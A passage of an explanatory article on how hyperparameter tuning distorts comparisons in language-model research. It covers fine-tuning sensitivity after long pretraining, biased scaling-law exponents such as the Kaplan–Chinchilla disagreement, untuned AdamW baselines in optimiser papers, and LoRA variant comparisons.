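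Random noise had a similar effect to fine-tuning. When the researchers added the same amount of noise to each model's weights, the models with longer pretraining degraded more. They explain this with a simplified network that learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but if noise of size γ then disturbs the weights, the feature also adds 2dγ²σ to the loss, where d is the network's width. Suppose 2dγ² is 0.5. A feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds 1, so learning it reduces the loss overall. A feature of strength 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.04 and adds 0.1, so learning it increases the loss overall. With larger disturbances, such as those from a higher learning rate, more pretraining starts to hurt sooner.

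The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger model may not have been trained for long enough to show the effect. The result therefore doesn't rule out the effect in large models that are trained for longer.

It is also unclear whether the number of tokens is the real cause. The OLMo-1B copies came from a single training run with a falling learning rate, so later copies had also trained at lower rates. Rofin and colleagues argue that this decay matters more than the token count alone, because it lets the model settle where the loss is more sharply curved. In SmolLM3, which has three billion weights, estimated curvature stayed flat while the pretraining rate was constant, then rose steeply once the rate began to fall. Forgetting during fine-tuning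 jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation, but they cite *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), in which controlling the curvature during pretraining reduced forgetting.

The final learning rate can't be the whole explanation, however. Springer and colleagues' small models all finished pretraining with a rate of zero, yet those pretrained for longer were still more sensitive. Either cause makes models harder to compare, because two models with the same number of weights can tolerate different maximum fine-tuning rates, and researchers may know little about the pretraining that made them differ.

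Later work on OLMo-1B suggests that even a careful learning-rate sweep leaves some performance unused, because other parts of the fine-tuning recipe also matter. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) again used the rate that did best on the fine-tuning task. Mixing pretraining examples into the fine-tuning data, or moving gradually from the pretraining objective to the new one, reduced the degradation from overtraining compared with switching abruptly.

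*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo on mathematics problems and found that longer pretraining can make the result more sensitive to small disturbances during training. A single run may therefore be less reliable after longer pretraining, so comparing models with different amounts of pretraining may take more seeds as well as separate sweeps.

### Comparisons that can share a recipe

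A shared recipe is easiest to justify when the models come from one family, have similar pretraining, and are fine-tuned using LoRA with the same data, schedule, batch size and rank. The learning rate should come from a sweep on similar models under similar conditions, and the differences between models should be much larger than 0.01 nats. A study of which Qwen3 size to fine-tune for a customer's task could meet these conditions. A comparison of ranks can also share a learning rate if α stays constant, so that s is proportional to 1/r.

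Researchers who compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, or one optimiser with another, need to sweep the learning rate separately for each method. Those who compare models with very different pretraining need a separate sweep for each model, and should say whether they chose the rate for performance on the new task or for retaining older abilities.

Even with separate sweeps, validation loss isn't a fair measure across model families. O'Neill and colleagues found that, before any fine-tuning, Llama models had lower losses than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks, yet their answers scored lower in the customers' evaluations. Researchers comparing families should therefore compare scores on the task itself.

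A fine-tuning recipe that is good enough to rank model sizes can still give the wrong rate of improvement with size. O'Neill and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses of six Qwen models after full fine-tuning on customer-support data. The curve's exponent, which measures how quickly loss falls as models grow, was 0.51 when all six models shared one learning rate and 0.33 when each used its best rate.

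## How uneven tuning distorts a scaling curve

O'Neill and colleagues' two exponents imply very different gains from size. Making a model ten times larger removes 69% of the loss that extra size can remove if the exponent is 0.51, as they found with a shared learning rate, but only 53% if it is 0.33, as they found with separately tuned rates. Developers use curves like these to decide how large a model to train, often at sizes where they can do only one run.

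### What a tuning gap does to the exponent

As models grow, their loss falls roughly along a power law:

L(N) = E + k / N^α

N is the number of parameters. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, L − E, is the reducible loss R. The constant k sets its level and the exponent α sets how fast it falls. On logarithmic axes, reducible loss against size is a straight line with slope −α, so two sizes are enough to calculate the exponent:

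α = ln(R_small / R_large) / ln(N_large / N_small)

Suppose one model is 100 times larger than another, and with good tuning the larger model reaches a reducible loss of 0.25 and the smaller one 1.00. The scaling exponent is then ln 4 / ln 100, or 0.30. The table shows how tuning gaps change this exponent. The last column extrapolates each scaling line to a third model, 100 times larger than the larger of these two.

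| Tuning gap | Small model | Large model | Exponent | Forecast for the third model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.063 |
| Small model 0.20 too high | 1.20 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.052 |
| Large model 0.10 too high | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.123 |
| Both 0.10 too high | 1.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.111 |
| Both 20% too high | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.075 |

Under-tuning the small models makes increasing model size look more helpful than it is, while under-tuning the large models makes it look less helpful. Each loss in the table is still a valid upper bound on the loss that model could reach with better tuning. But the exponent fitted to untuned runs can be too high or too low, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true exponent.

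Equal gaps would not change the ranking of the two models, but here they flatten the curve, because 0.10 is a much larger share of 0.25 than of 1.00. Only a proportional gap leaves the exponent unchanged, unless researchers estimate E from the same runs. In that case, equal gaps can also give the right exponent, because a constant excess raises the estimate of E. When the models share settings, there is no reason to expect the gaps to be either equal or proportional.

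When a curve is fitted to more than two model sizes, errors at the smallest and largest sizes change the forecast most. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, derive the effect for a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the losses. Suppose the line is fitted to four models, each twice the size of the one before, and used to forecast the loss of a model three doublings beyond the largest. By their formula, a reducible loss that is 1% too high at the smallest size lowers the forecast by about 1.1%. The same error raises the forecast by about 1.6% at the largest size, but lowers it by only 0.2% at the second-smallest.

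### Settings borrowed from the other end of the curve

The direction of the bias depends on which models the shared settings suit. *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (Ivgi, Carmon and Berant, 2022) pretrained eight small models with the same design as BERT, Google's 2018 language model. The smallest had about 10,000 parameters. The study fine-tuned each model five times on each of nine language tasks, first with the settings of the much larger BERT-Base and then with settings tuned for each size.

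The table gives the exponents for six tasks, with error rate in place of loss. R² is the share of the variation that the fitted line explains, so 1 is a perfect fit.

| Task | Exponent, tuned | Exponent, BERT-Base settings | R², tuned | R², BERT-Base settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding answers in a passage (SQuAD 1.1) | 0.22 ± 0.01 | 0.30 ± 0.07 | 0.998 | 0.830 |
| Does this sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 0.14 ± 0.05 | 0.18 ± 0.08 | 0.965 | 0.867 |
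| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 0.10 ± 0.03 | 0.971 | 0.933 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 0.10 ± 0.02 | 0.11 ± 0.02 | 0.951 | 0.960 |
| School reading exams (RACE) | 0.06 ± 0.02 | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.916 | 0.949 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.749 | 0.838 |

The fine-tuning settings suited a large model, so the small models fell furthest short of their best performance and the untuned curves were too steep. On SQuAD 1.1, the untuned curve implies that a model ten times larger makes 50% fewer errors, while the tuned curve implies 40% fewer. Forecasts for larger models based on the untuned curves were therefore too optimistic.

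Most of the differences are within the margins of error. Their direction is more convincing, since the untuned exponent was higher on six of the nine tasks and the same, to two decimal places, on the other three. On three tasks the line fitted better without tuning, though on two of those even the tuned models followed a power law only loosely.

Settings that suit a small model cause the opposite error. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how best to pretrain when text is scarce but computing power is plentiful. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same 200 million tokens, repeated for several epochs. Larger models memorise repeated text more easily, so they need stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights throughout training to limit overfitting.

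| Best setting | 150M | 300M | 600M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Epochs | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Weight decay | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

When Kim and colleagues tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs at every model size, the loss fell steadily with size, from about 3.8 to about 3.5. When they kept the 150M model's weight decay of 0.8 for the larger models and tuned only the other two settings, the curve was no longer monotonic, so a larger model could have a higher loss than a smaller one. When they instead kept the 150M model's 16 epochs, the curve leveled off too early. With the customary weight decay of 0.1, the 1.4B model did worse than the 600M model, even though they had tuned its learning rate and epochs.

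When tuned, the larger models reached lower losses, but a researcher who saw only one of those untuned curves could reasonably conclude that larger models don't help when data are scarce. The exponent is much less certain than this result. Kim and colleagues estimate it at 1.02, but they fitted three unknowns (E, k and α) to four sizes, which leaves little data to check the fit against.

### Kaplan, Hoffmann and the best size for a budget

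The best-known disagreement about scaling concerns a different exponent. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget C has to choose between a larger model and more data. If N* is the size that gives the lowest loss for the budget, the exponent a describes how it grows:

N* ∝ C^a

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated the exponent a at 0.88 in 2020, or 0.73 after a correction for their batch size. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put it at 0.5 in 2022. If compute grows 100 times, an exponent of 0.5 means that model size and data should each grow ten times, while an exponent of 0.73 means that model size should grow 29 times and data only 3.5 times.

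At large compute budgets, the two rules give very different model sizes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) writes out Kaplan's adjusted rule, which gives about 810 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens for a budget of 5.88 × 10²³ operations. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which has about 70 billion parameters, on about 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed larger models that had used similar amounts of compute. By then, Kaplan's rule had influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

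*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected one thing at a time to find the cause of the disagreement. The study used more than 900 training runs, with 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters and 12 compute budgets, each double the last. For each budget, it found the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted a line through those sizes. It did this on two collections of web text, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2.

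| Setup | Type of correction | a, RefinedWeb | a, OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | None | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Last layer counted | Accounting | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | Tuning | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Learning-rate decay added | Tuning | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Settings tuned for each size, no decay | Tuning | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The final setup leaves out the decay, so its exponent of 0.497 should be compared with 0.602, not 0.571. On RefinedWeb, the exponent fell by 0.338 in total, with 0.129 due to accounting and 0.209 due to tuning.

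**Counting the last layer.** The last layer of a language model turns its internal signal into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they calculated size and compute. The omission hardly matters for a large model, but the layer makes up 94% of Porian and colleagues' smallest model and only 8% of their largest. Leaving it out understates a small model's size and compute by the same factor. Suppose the best size really grows tenfold when compute grows a hundredfold, so the exponent a is 0.5. If the smaller model appears half as large as it is, the best size appears to grow 20-fold and compute 200-fold, and the exponent becomes ln 20 / ln 200, or 0.57. This error is separate from tuning because the training runs stay the same.

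Training usually starts with a warmup, during which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. Kaplan's warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.57 billion tokens, at every model size. At 20 tokens per parameter, roughly Hoffmann's recommendation, a 5-million-parameter model sees only about 100 million tokens, so it would finish training less than 7% of the way through the warmup. Small models therefore needed far more data to train properly than they would have with a shorter warmup. This made very small models trained on a lot of data seem best at low compute budgets, so the best model size appeared to grow too fast as compute increased. Porian and colleagues corrected this by setting the warmup's length in tokens equal to the model's parameter count.

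**Learning rate and batch size.** The shared batch held about 524,000 tokens, so the same small model would have trained for only about 200 steps. Porian and colleagues ran a separate sweep of 642 runs on six models and fitted rules for the best settings at each size. At 5 million parameters, the best batch was 13 times smaller than the shared one and the best learning rate was four times higher. At 901 million, the best batch was 2.5 times larger and the best learning rate was only a fifth lower. The shared settings were nearly right for models with 200 to 350 million parameters but badly wrong for the smallest. They also had to tune β₂, which controls how much earlier gradients affect the optimiser's updates, because its usual value worked poorly with small batches.

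Learning-rate decay, the gradual lowering of the rate towards the end of training, had little effect on the exponent a. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that Kaplan's poorly matched decay caused the disagreement. Porian and colleagues found that proper decay lowered the loss substantially, including at the largest budgets, but reduced a by only about 0.03. The exponent depends on which model size does best at a given budget, and if decay helps all sizes about equally, the same size still does best. A poor setting can therefore make every model perform much worse without much changing the recommended size.

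The order in which researchers make the corrections seems to have little effect on how much each one contributes. When Porian and colleagues tuned the learning rate, batch size and β₂ for each model size but restored the counting error and the long warmup, they got an exponent of 0.717. Tuning those settings first therefore lowers the exponent by 0.118, compared with 0.105 when they are tuned last. The 0.717 is also very close to Kaplan's adjusted value of 0.73, as expected if that adjustment accounted for the batch size and left the other errors in place.

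Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute the disagreement mainly to how parameters were counted. They used the loss formula that Hoffmann's group had fitted to simulate 20 models in Kaplan's size range. When they left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into the model's internal signal and back, they got an exponent close to 0.73. However, their explanation starts from Kaplan's adjusted exponent, not the raw 0.88, so it doesn't cover the part of the gap that the adjustment had already removed. The two groups agree that counting matters but disagree about how much of the remaining difference comes from the warmup.

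The strongest objection to the exponent of 0.497 is that the tuning may have favoured it. Porian and colleagues trained each model in the sweep on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann recommended, so the settings might suit that ratio better than others. They used the losses recorded during those runs to estimate what tuning for every ratio would have given, and the exponent moved by less than 0.032, away from Kaplan's. They also tried 12 other combinations of learning rate and batch size on the 901-million-parameter model, which was not in the sweep, and none beat the one their rules predicted. The objection therefore probably doesn't change the conclusion.

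Good tuning doesn't produce an exponent of 0.5 everywhere, though. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) lists exponents of 0.450, 0.524 and 0.578 from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that also tuned its settings, each for different training data. The highest is for OpenWebText2. Porian and colleagues, who got 0.518 on that dataset, suspect that DeepSeek repeated some of the data. A difference of 0.05 between two studies may therefore have nothing to do with tuning, but the differences here are far too small to explain an exponent of 0.88. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested Hoffmann's analysis against several kinds of error and found that its recommendation held up.

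### Why small models need more tuning

In Porian and colleagues' experiments, shortening the warmup and tuning the other settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at the smallest compute budgets, but by very little at the largest. Lourie and colleagues measured this sensitivity to training settings directly by training thousands of models with random settings.

They used seven model sizes, from 4 million to 268 million parameters. For each run, they drew seven settings at random from very wide ranges, including the learning rate (0.00001 to 0.1), batch size, weight decay and warmup. The four smallest sizes got more than 800 configurations each, the next two got 128 each, and the largest got 64. To see how much tuning a scaling law needs, they fitted curves to the four smallest sizes using only some of the configurations, then compared the forecasts with the best losses the larger models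 reached in the full search.

| Configurations per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate a law reliably |
| 64 | A clear law, but weak forecasts |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Other improvements made a visible law more precise, whereas too little tuning left nothing to fit. Choosing the best settings separately for each amount of training data halved the squared error of the forecasts for the 268M model, and adding learning-rate decay cut it by 98%. In the full search with decay, the forecasts were typically within 0.005 bits per character. (Bits per character is the loss in base-2 logarithms, divided by the number of characters instead of tokens.)

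The share of configurations within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. If a researcher tries four random configurations at each size, the chance that at least one comes that close is 28% for the small model and 73% for the large one. Reaching 73% for the small model takes 16 tries. Using the same number of runs at each size therefore tunes the large models better and tends to make the curve too steep.

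Even a configuration within 0.1 bits is a long way from the best by the standards of an accurate forecast. How fast further runs close the gap depends on γ, which Lourie and colleagues call the effective number of hyperparameters. Near the best settings, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from them. If γ independent directions matter, the share of random draws within a loss of ε of the best is proportional to ε^(γ/2). The best of M draws falls in roughly the top 1/M, so its expected excess loss is proportional to

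M^(−2/γ)

Quadrupling the number of runs halves the excess if γ is 4. If γ is 1, it cuts the excess to a sixteenth, as long as chance differences between seeds are small. Lourie and colleagues found that γ fell towards 1 as the models grew, so extra runs also shrink the excess faster for large models.

These results show how many runs an uninformed search needs, and a scaling study with better-chosen settings may need fewer than 256 per size. Random draws from such wide ranges include many settings that no experienced researcher would try, and four sensible learning rates around a known good value could easily beat 16 random configurations. The results also come from pretraining, and Springer and colleagues found that sensitivity in fine-tuning depends on the length of pretraining as well as on model size.

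Thorough tuning at small sizes also takes little compute. If training data grow in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of that size, and Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million. A search of 256 configurations at 4 million parameters therefore uses about 0.4% of the compute needed for a single run at a billion.

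### How much parameter counting matters

Unlike Porian and colleagues, Lourie and colleagues conclude that the way parameters are counted makes little difference compared with tuning. They tried six ways of counting, with and without the first and last layers and the compute used by attention, and each gave a reasonable scaling law. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, however, including the last layer in the count changed the exponent by 0.13, more than either tuning correction did.

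The small models in both studies consist mostly of the last layer, so counting matters in both. The two groups judged its effect differently. Lourie and colleagues looked at whether a law appeared and how well it forecast the loss, while Porian and colleagues measured how the best model size grows with compute. Their results can both be right, because a different count can move the points to a new curve that is just as smooth but has a different slope. Someone who only wants to know whether loss falls predictably can probably use any consistent count, but someone choosing a model size can't.

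A third study, *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), supports this caution. It surveyed how researchers fit scaling laws and found that leaving out embedding parameters gave substantially different laws, and that the differences grew at large scales.

### Clean curves with the wrong slope

A poor fit to the scaling line can reveal uneven tuning, but only when the mistakes are isolated. When Ivgi and colleagues pretrained their models, a few had higher losses than expected from the other sizes. These runs had stopped too early, and with longer training their losses fell to the expected values. If the tuning gap instead changes smoothly with size, the points can still lie close to a line with the wrong slope.

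In Porian and colleagues' reproduction of Kaplan on RefinedWeb, the uncorrected exponent was 0.835, with an R² of 0.999 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 0.85. The fully tuned exponent was 0.497, with an R² of 0.997. The uncorrected fit was slightly better, but its confidence interval was far from the tuned value. A confidence interval reflects the scatter of the points around the line, so it doesn't account for the kinds of error that all the uncorrected points shared.

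Errors can also cancel in one curve but not in another. Kaplan's setup overstated the loss of small models and understated their compute. These errors nearly offset each other in a graph of the lowest loss at each compute budget, so the uncorrected curve almost matched the fully tuned one. The recommended model sizes were still very different. If two studies agree on how loss falls with compute, that is therefore weak evidence that they agree on how to divide compute between model size and training data.

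*(Mis)Fitting* tested the effect of the learning rate alone. The best rate was 0.004 for models with 12 million parameters and 0.001 for models with a billion. Li and colleagues compared sweeping the rate at every size with fixing one rate for all sizes, and the resulting scaling laws varied dramatically. One of the fixed rates, 0.001, gave the lowest fitting error, so choosing the analysis with the best fit would have favoured an untuned curve. Surprisingly, pooling the runs at every learning rate gave almost the same law as keeping only the best runs. The bad rates may have raised the losses by similar proportions at each size, but relying on this elsewhere would be risky.

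The bias from a shared rate also depends on the optimiser. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted the best learning rate against model size for several optimisers. Its exponents imply that, at sizes large enough for a simple power law to hold, a hundredfold increase in size lowers the best rate about 11-fold for AdamW, 7-fold for Muon and 17-fold for ADANA, a new optimiser. If researchers tune each optimiser on a small model and keep its rate as the model grows, ADANA's rate will exceed its best value by the largest factor, which can make ADANA's advantage appear to shrink with size.

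Forecasts far beyond the tested sizes can be unreliable even when every size is carefully tuned. Lourie and colleagues fitted several scaling laws to independent samples of 128 runs per size. The laws agreed near the data but diverged farther out, because results from small models provide little evidence about the irreducible loss. The same problem affected their comparison of two Transformer designs, pre-norm and post-norm, which differ in where they place the layers that rescale the internal signal. Pre-norm did better at the sizes they tested, up to 134 million parameters. When they estimated a separate irreducible loss for each design, the curves crossed and post-norm did better at larger sizes, but when they assumed the same irreducible loss for both, pre-norm stayed ahead. Post-norm was also harder to tune, and its curve still showed signs of inadequate tuning after more than 500 configurations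 at each of the two smaller sizes.

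## Untuned baselines and exaggerated gains

A paper that proposes a new training method usually reports how far it beats an established one, the baseline. The new method has no standard settings, so its developers have to search for some, and each variant they try along the way tunes it a little more. The baseline comes with settings from an earlier paper, and copying them is cheap and looks fair. If the copied settings are poor, the reported gain includes the baseline's tuning gap:

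reported gain = true gain + baseline's tuning gap − new method's tuning gap

Suppose the new method scores 70%, its best possible score, and the baseline scores 66% with copied settings but could reach 69% with tuning. The paper reports a gain of 4 points, but 3 of them come from the difference in tuning. The baseline needed the careful sweep because it scored lower. This can happen without bad faith, and the error can spread when later papers copy the same settings to keep their results comparable.

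In an early case, *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) tuned the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, alongside two newer designs with better published results. The LSTM beat both on two of three datasets. Tuning improved one of the newer designs much less than it improved the LSTM, probably because that design's developers had already tuned it more extensively. Melis and his co-authors call such extra tuning nearly unavoidable when people develop a model.

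### Faster optimisers than AdamW

Many papers have proposed optimisers that pretrain language models faster than AdamW. A speedup of 2 means AdamW would need twice as much training to reach the same loss. This measure magnifies small tuning errors, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, point out that if loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40% in compute. By the same formula, if poor settings raise AdamW's loss by 3.5%, an optimiser that is no better than well-tuned AdamW will look twice as fast.

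In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested how many of the claimed speedups hold up against a well-tuned baseline. Of the ten claims they list, eight are for a twofold speedup and one is for a threefold speedup. They compared eleven optimisers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the models on one to eight times the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann's group recommended.

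The researchers tuned each optimiser by coordinate descent, which changes one setting at a time. They tried every value on a list for one setting while holding the others fixed, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They then moved to the next setting, and stopped when a full round brought no further improvement. In one example with AdamW, doubling the warmup to 2,000 steps lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and halving the batch size lowered it to 3.263. This method needs far fewer runs than a full grid search, but it can miss settings that help only in combination.

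Full searches required too much compute for most of the larger models, so Wen and colleagues identified the settings whose best values changed with scale and retuned only those. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they predicted the values from curves fitted to results from the smaller models. They checked the prediction for AdamW with a full search at the smallest data budget, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

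The AdamW baseline in many papers was badly tuned. Seven papers used a recipe from GPT-3 with a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimiser with no real advantage could therefore have appeared twice as fast as AdamW with the old recipe.

None of the other optimisers was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The best were matrix-based optimisers such as Muon and SOAP, which transform the gradient of a whole weight matrix at once, whereas AdamW rescales each weight's gradient separately. They were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models of up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that size, the speedup didn't improve results on ten standard benchmarks, where the model trained with AdamW averaged 67.15% and the one trained with Muon averaged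 66.98%.

SOAP's original paper claimed a speedup of 1.4, which was closer than the other claims to what Wen and colleagues measured. It was also one of the few papers with a separate sweep for the baseline. Another optimiser, Sophia, was also compared against AdamW with a tuned learning rate, but the software didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than usual. With shuffled data, Sophia showed no significant speedup on models below 500 million parameters. A tuned baseline can therefore still mislead if something unusual in the setup makes it perform worse.

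Giving every optimiser the same settings would still have made the comparison unfair, because even optimisers with similar designs can need different settings. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion but about 0.1 for AdamW. In one experiment, doubling SOAP's learning rate eliminated its lead over MARS, a variant of AdamW that reduces gradient noise.

### A second benchmark with a different ranking

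Careful tuning does not guarantee that researchers will agree. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained about 2,900 models, using roughly 30,000 GPU hours, and found a different order. On models with 720 million parameters, the clear winners were MARS and AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower-moving average of past gradients to AdamW. In Wen and colleagues' study, MARS came behind Muon and SOAP. (They did not test AdEMAMix.)

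Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size. Their batches held at least 400,000 tokens, while Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned experiments used small models and batches of roughly 20,000 to 100,000. Small batches give noisier gradients, which should favour optimisers that average out noise. But this doesn't fit the results for MARS, which did badly with Semenov and colleagues' smallest batches and improved as the batches grew. Small batches also can't explain the ranking at 720 million parameters, where each batch held a million tokens.

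The range of learning rates is a better explanation for the larger models. Wen and colleagues swept the rate more extensively at 520 million parameters and generally found the best values between 0.004 and 0.008. Semenov and colleagues used rates of 0.001 to 0.002, which they carried over from smaller models and, for some optimisers, did not retune. Their results suggest that this hurt some optimisers more than others. When they tried five rates on a model with 124 million parameters, SOAP and an improved version of Muon did best at 0.002, the highest rate tested, so a higher one might have been better. MARS did about equally well at every rate, so a narrow search would have made little difference to it.

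The two groups also ran Muon differently. Wen and colleagues tuned a separate learning rate for the embedding layers, which improved Muon's results. Semenov and colleagues found that the original Muon, which applies no weight decay to most of the weight matrices, did much worse than a version that applies it everywhere. A paper that uses the original version as its baseline may therefore be comparing against a weak form of Muon.

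Default settings in popular software can also decide how optimizers rank. Semenov and colleagues trained models with 583 million parameters in conditions close to those of SOAP's original paper. That paper had used the defaults of a common codebase: very low weight decay, a learning rate that fell only to 10% of its peak, and an extra term in the loss. When Semenov and colleagues raised the weight decay, let the learning rate fall to 1% of its peak and dropped the extra term, AdamW overtook SOAP. So the SOAP paper, which Wen and colleagues single out for tuning its baseline, probably still understated AdamW's performance.

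The two benchmarks can differ without either being wrong. The best optimiser may depend on the batch size and the length of training, and the groups had no shared standard for a fair search. In both benchmarks, other optimisers can beat AdamW, by a margin that depends strongly on AdamW's settings.

### Whether the speedup shrinks with size

Qiu and colleagues dispute the fall to 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters, which matters most to developers because they want to train much larger models. They extensively tuned AdamW and three matrix-based optimisers, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, on a model with 190 million parameters. They then scaled the learning rate and weight decay for larger models using rules they had worked out for each optimiser. The matrix-based optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters.

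When Qiu and colleagues kept the matrix-based optimisers' settings constant instead, the speedups quickly disappeared as the models grew. Scaling Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW also reduced its speedup to less than 1.1 on the largest model. The borrowed rule made the new method look worse than it was, which is the opposite of the usual bias. Qiu and colleagues checked their own rules by halving and doubling the predicted values for the larger models, and this never improved the results.

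This could explain at least part of the decline that Wen and colleagues saw. They had concluded that the learning rate was the only Muon setting that needed retuning with scale, so they kept its weight decay fixed as the models grew. Qiu and colleagues found that a fixed weight decay happens to work for AdamW but can work badly for Muon. Wen and colleagues' full search at 1.2 billion parameters covered only AdamW, so it couldn't have revealed a problem with Muon's settings.

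*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same lead author, also points to weight decay. With standard weight decay, Muon's speedup at 1.2 billion parameters was again only about 10%. But a modified version, which holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant instead of controlling it with weight decay, was 20–30% faster than AdamW. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the modified version also finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, though the researchers picked the settings for both optimisers by hand, so some of that difference could still come from tuning.

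The fitted curves in the 2025 study predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but results from larger models now make this look unlikely. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on trillions of tokens at NVIDIA, and both Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW. They transferred learning rates between optimisers by matching the typical size of the updates. Qiu and colleagues consider this rule incorrect for scaling Muon, but a poor learning rate for Muon would only have reduced its lead. A poor rate for AdamW could have exaggerated that lead, so it is more certain that Muon beat AdamW than by how much.

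Tuning both optimisers equally doesn't remove Muon's advantage either, at least on small models. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, tried 23 configurations each of Muon and AdamW on two language models and two image-classification tasks, then trained the best ones with five seeds. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 matched pairs. On the two language models, its loss was 4.8% and 7.0% lower on average. These comparisons used equal amounts of data. With equal training time, AdamW did better on language, because each step took much longer with the version of Muon they used.

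Akhtar and colleagues also calculated the effect of trying only one configuration, chosen at random from the 23. Muon's average loss during training would be 13.7% above that of its best configuration, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. Leaving both optimisers untuned would therefore tend to hide some of Muon's advantage. Untuned comparisons exaggerate a new method's gains only if its developers tuned it better than the baseline, or if the shared settings happen to suit it.

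### LoRA and its variants

Fine-tuning research has the same problem. Lee and colleagues surveyed 64 LoRA papers and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate and only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together. Yet some claimed improvements were large. The paper on PiSSA, a LoRA variant, reported an accuracy gain of around 10% on the GSM8K mathematics problems, and the paper on DoRA, another variant, reported a 37.2% gain on common-sense reasoning.

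Lee and colleagues compared ordinary LoRA with nine variants, which change it in three ways. Some start the matrices A and B from different values. PiSSA, for example, takes them from the strongest components of the original weight matrix, and MiLoRA from the weakest. Others change the form of the correction. DoRA, for example, learns the size and direction of the weights separately. One variant, LoFT, changes the optimiser's steps to make them more like those of full fine-tuning.

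They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B for mathematics with all ten methods at rank 128, using learning rates that spanned three powers of ten and three runs at each rate. At their best rates, the ten methods scored within 0.84 percentage points of each other, and the top two were 0.02 points apart. But some of those best rates were at most a tenth of ordinary LoRA's, so a single shared rate would have made some methods look much worse than others.

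The results for Gemma-3-1B show how large the false gains can be. The table gives accuracy on mathematics with batches of 64.

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.12 | 13.67 | +4.55 |
| 0.0002 | 17.54 | 20.68 | +3.14 |
| 0.00063 | 20.46 | 19.11 | −1.35 |
| 0.0011 | 19.83 | 15.53 | −4.30 |
| Best rate for each | 20.46 | 20.68 | +0.22 |

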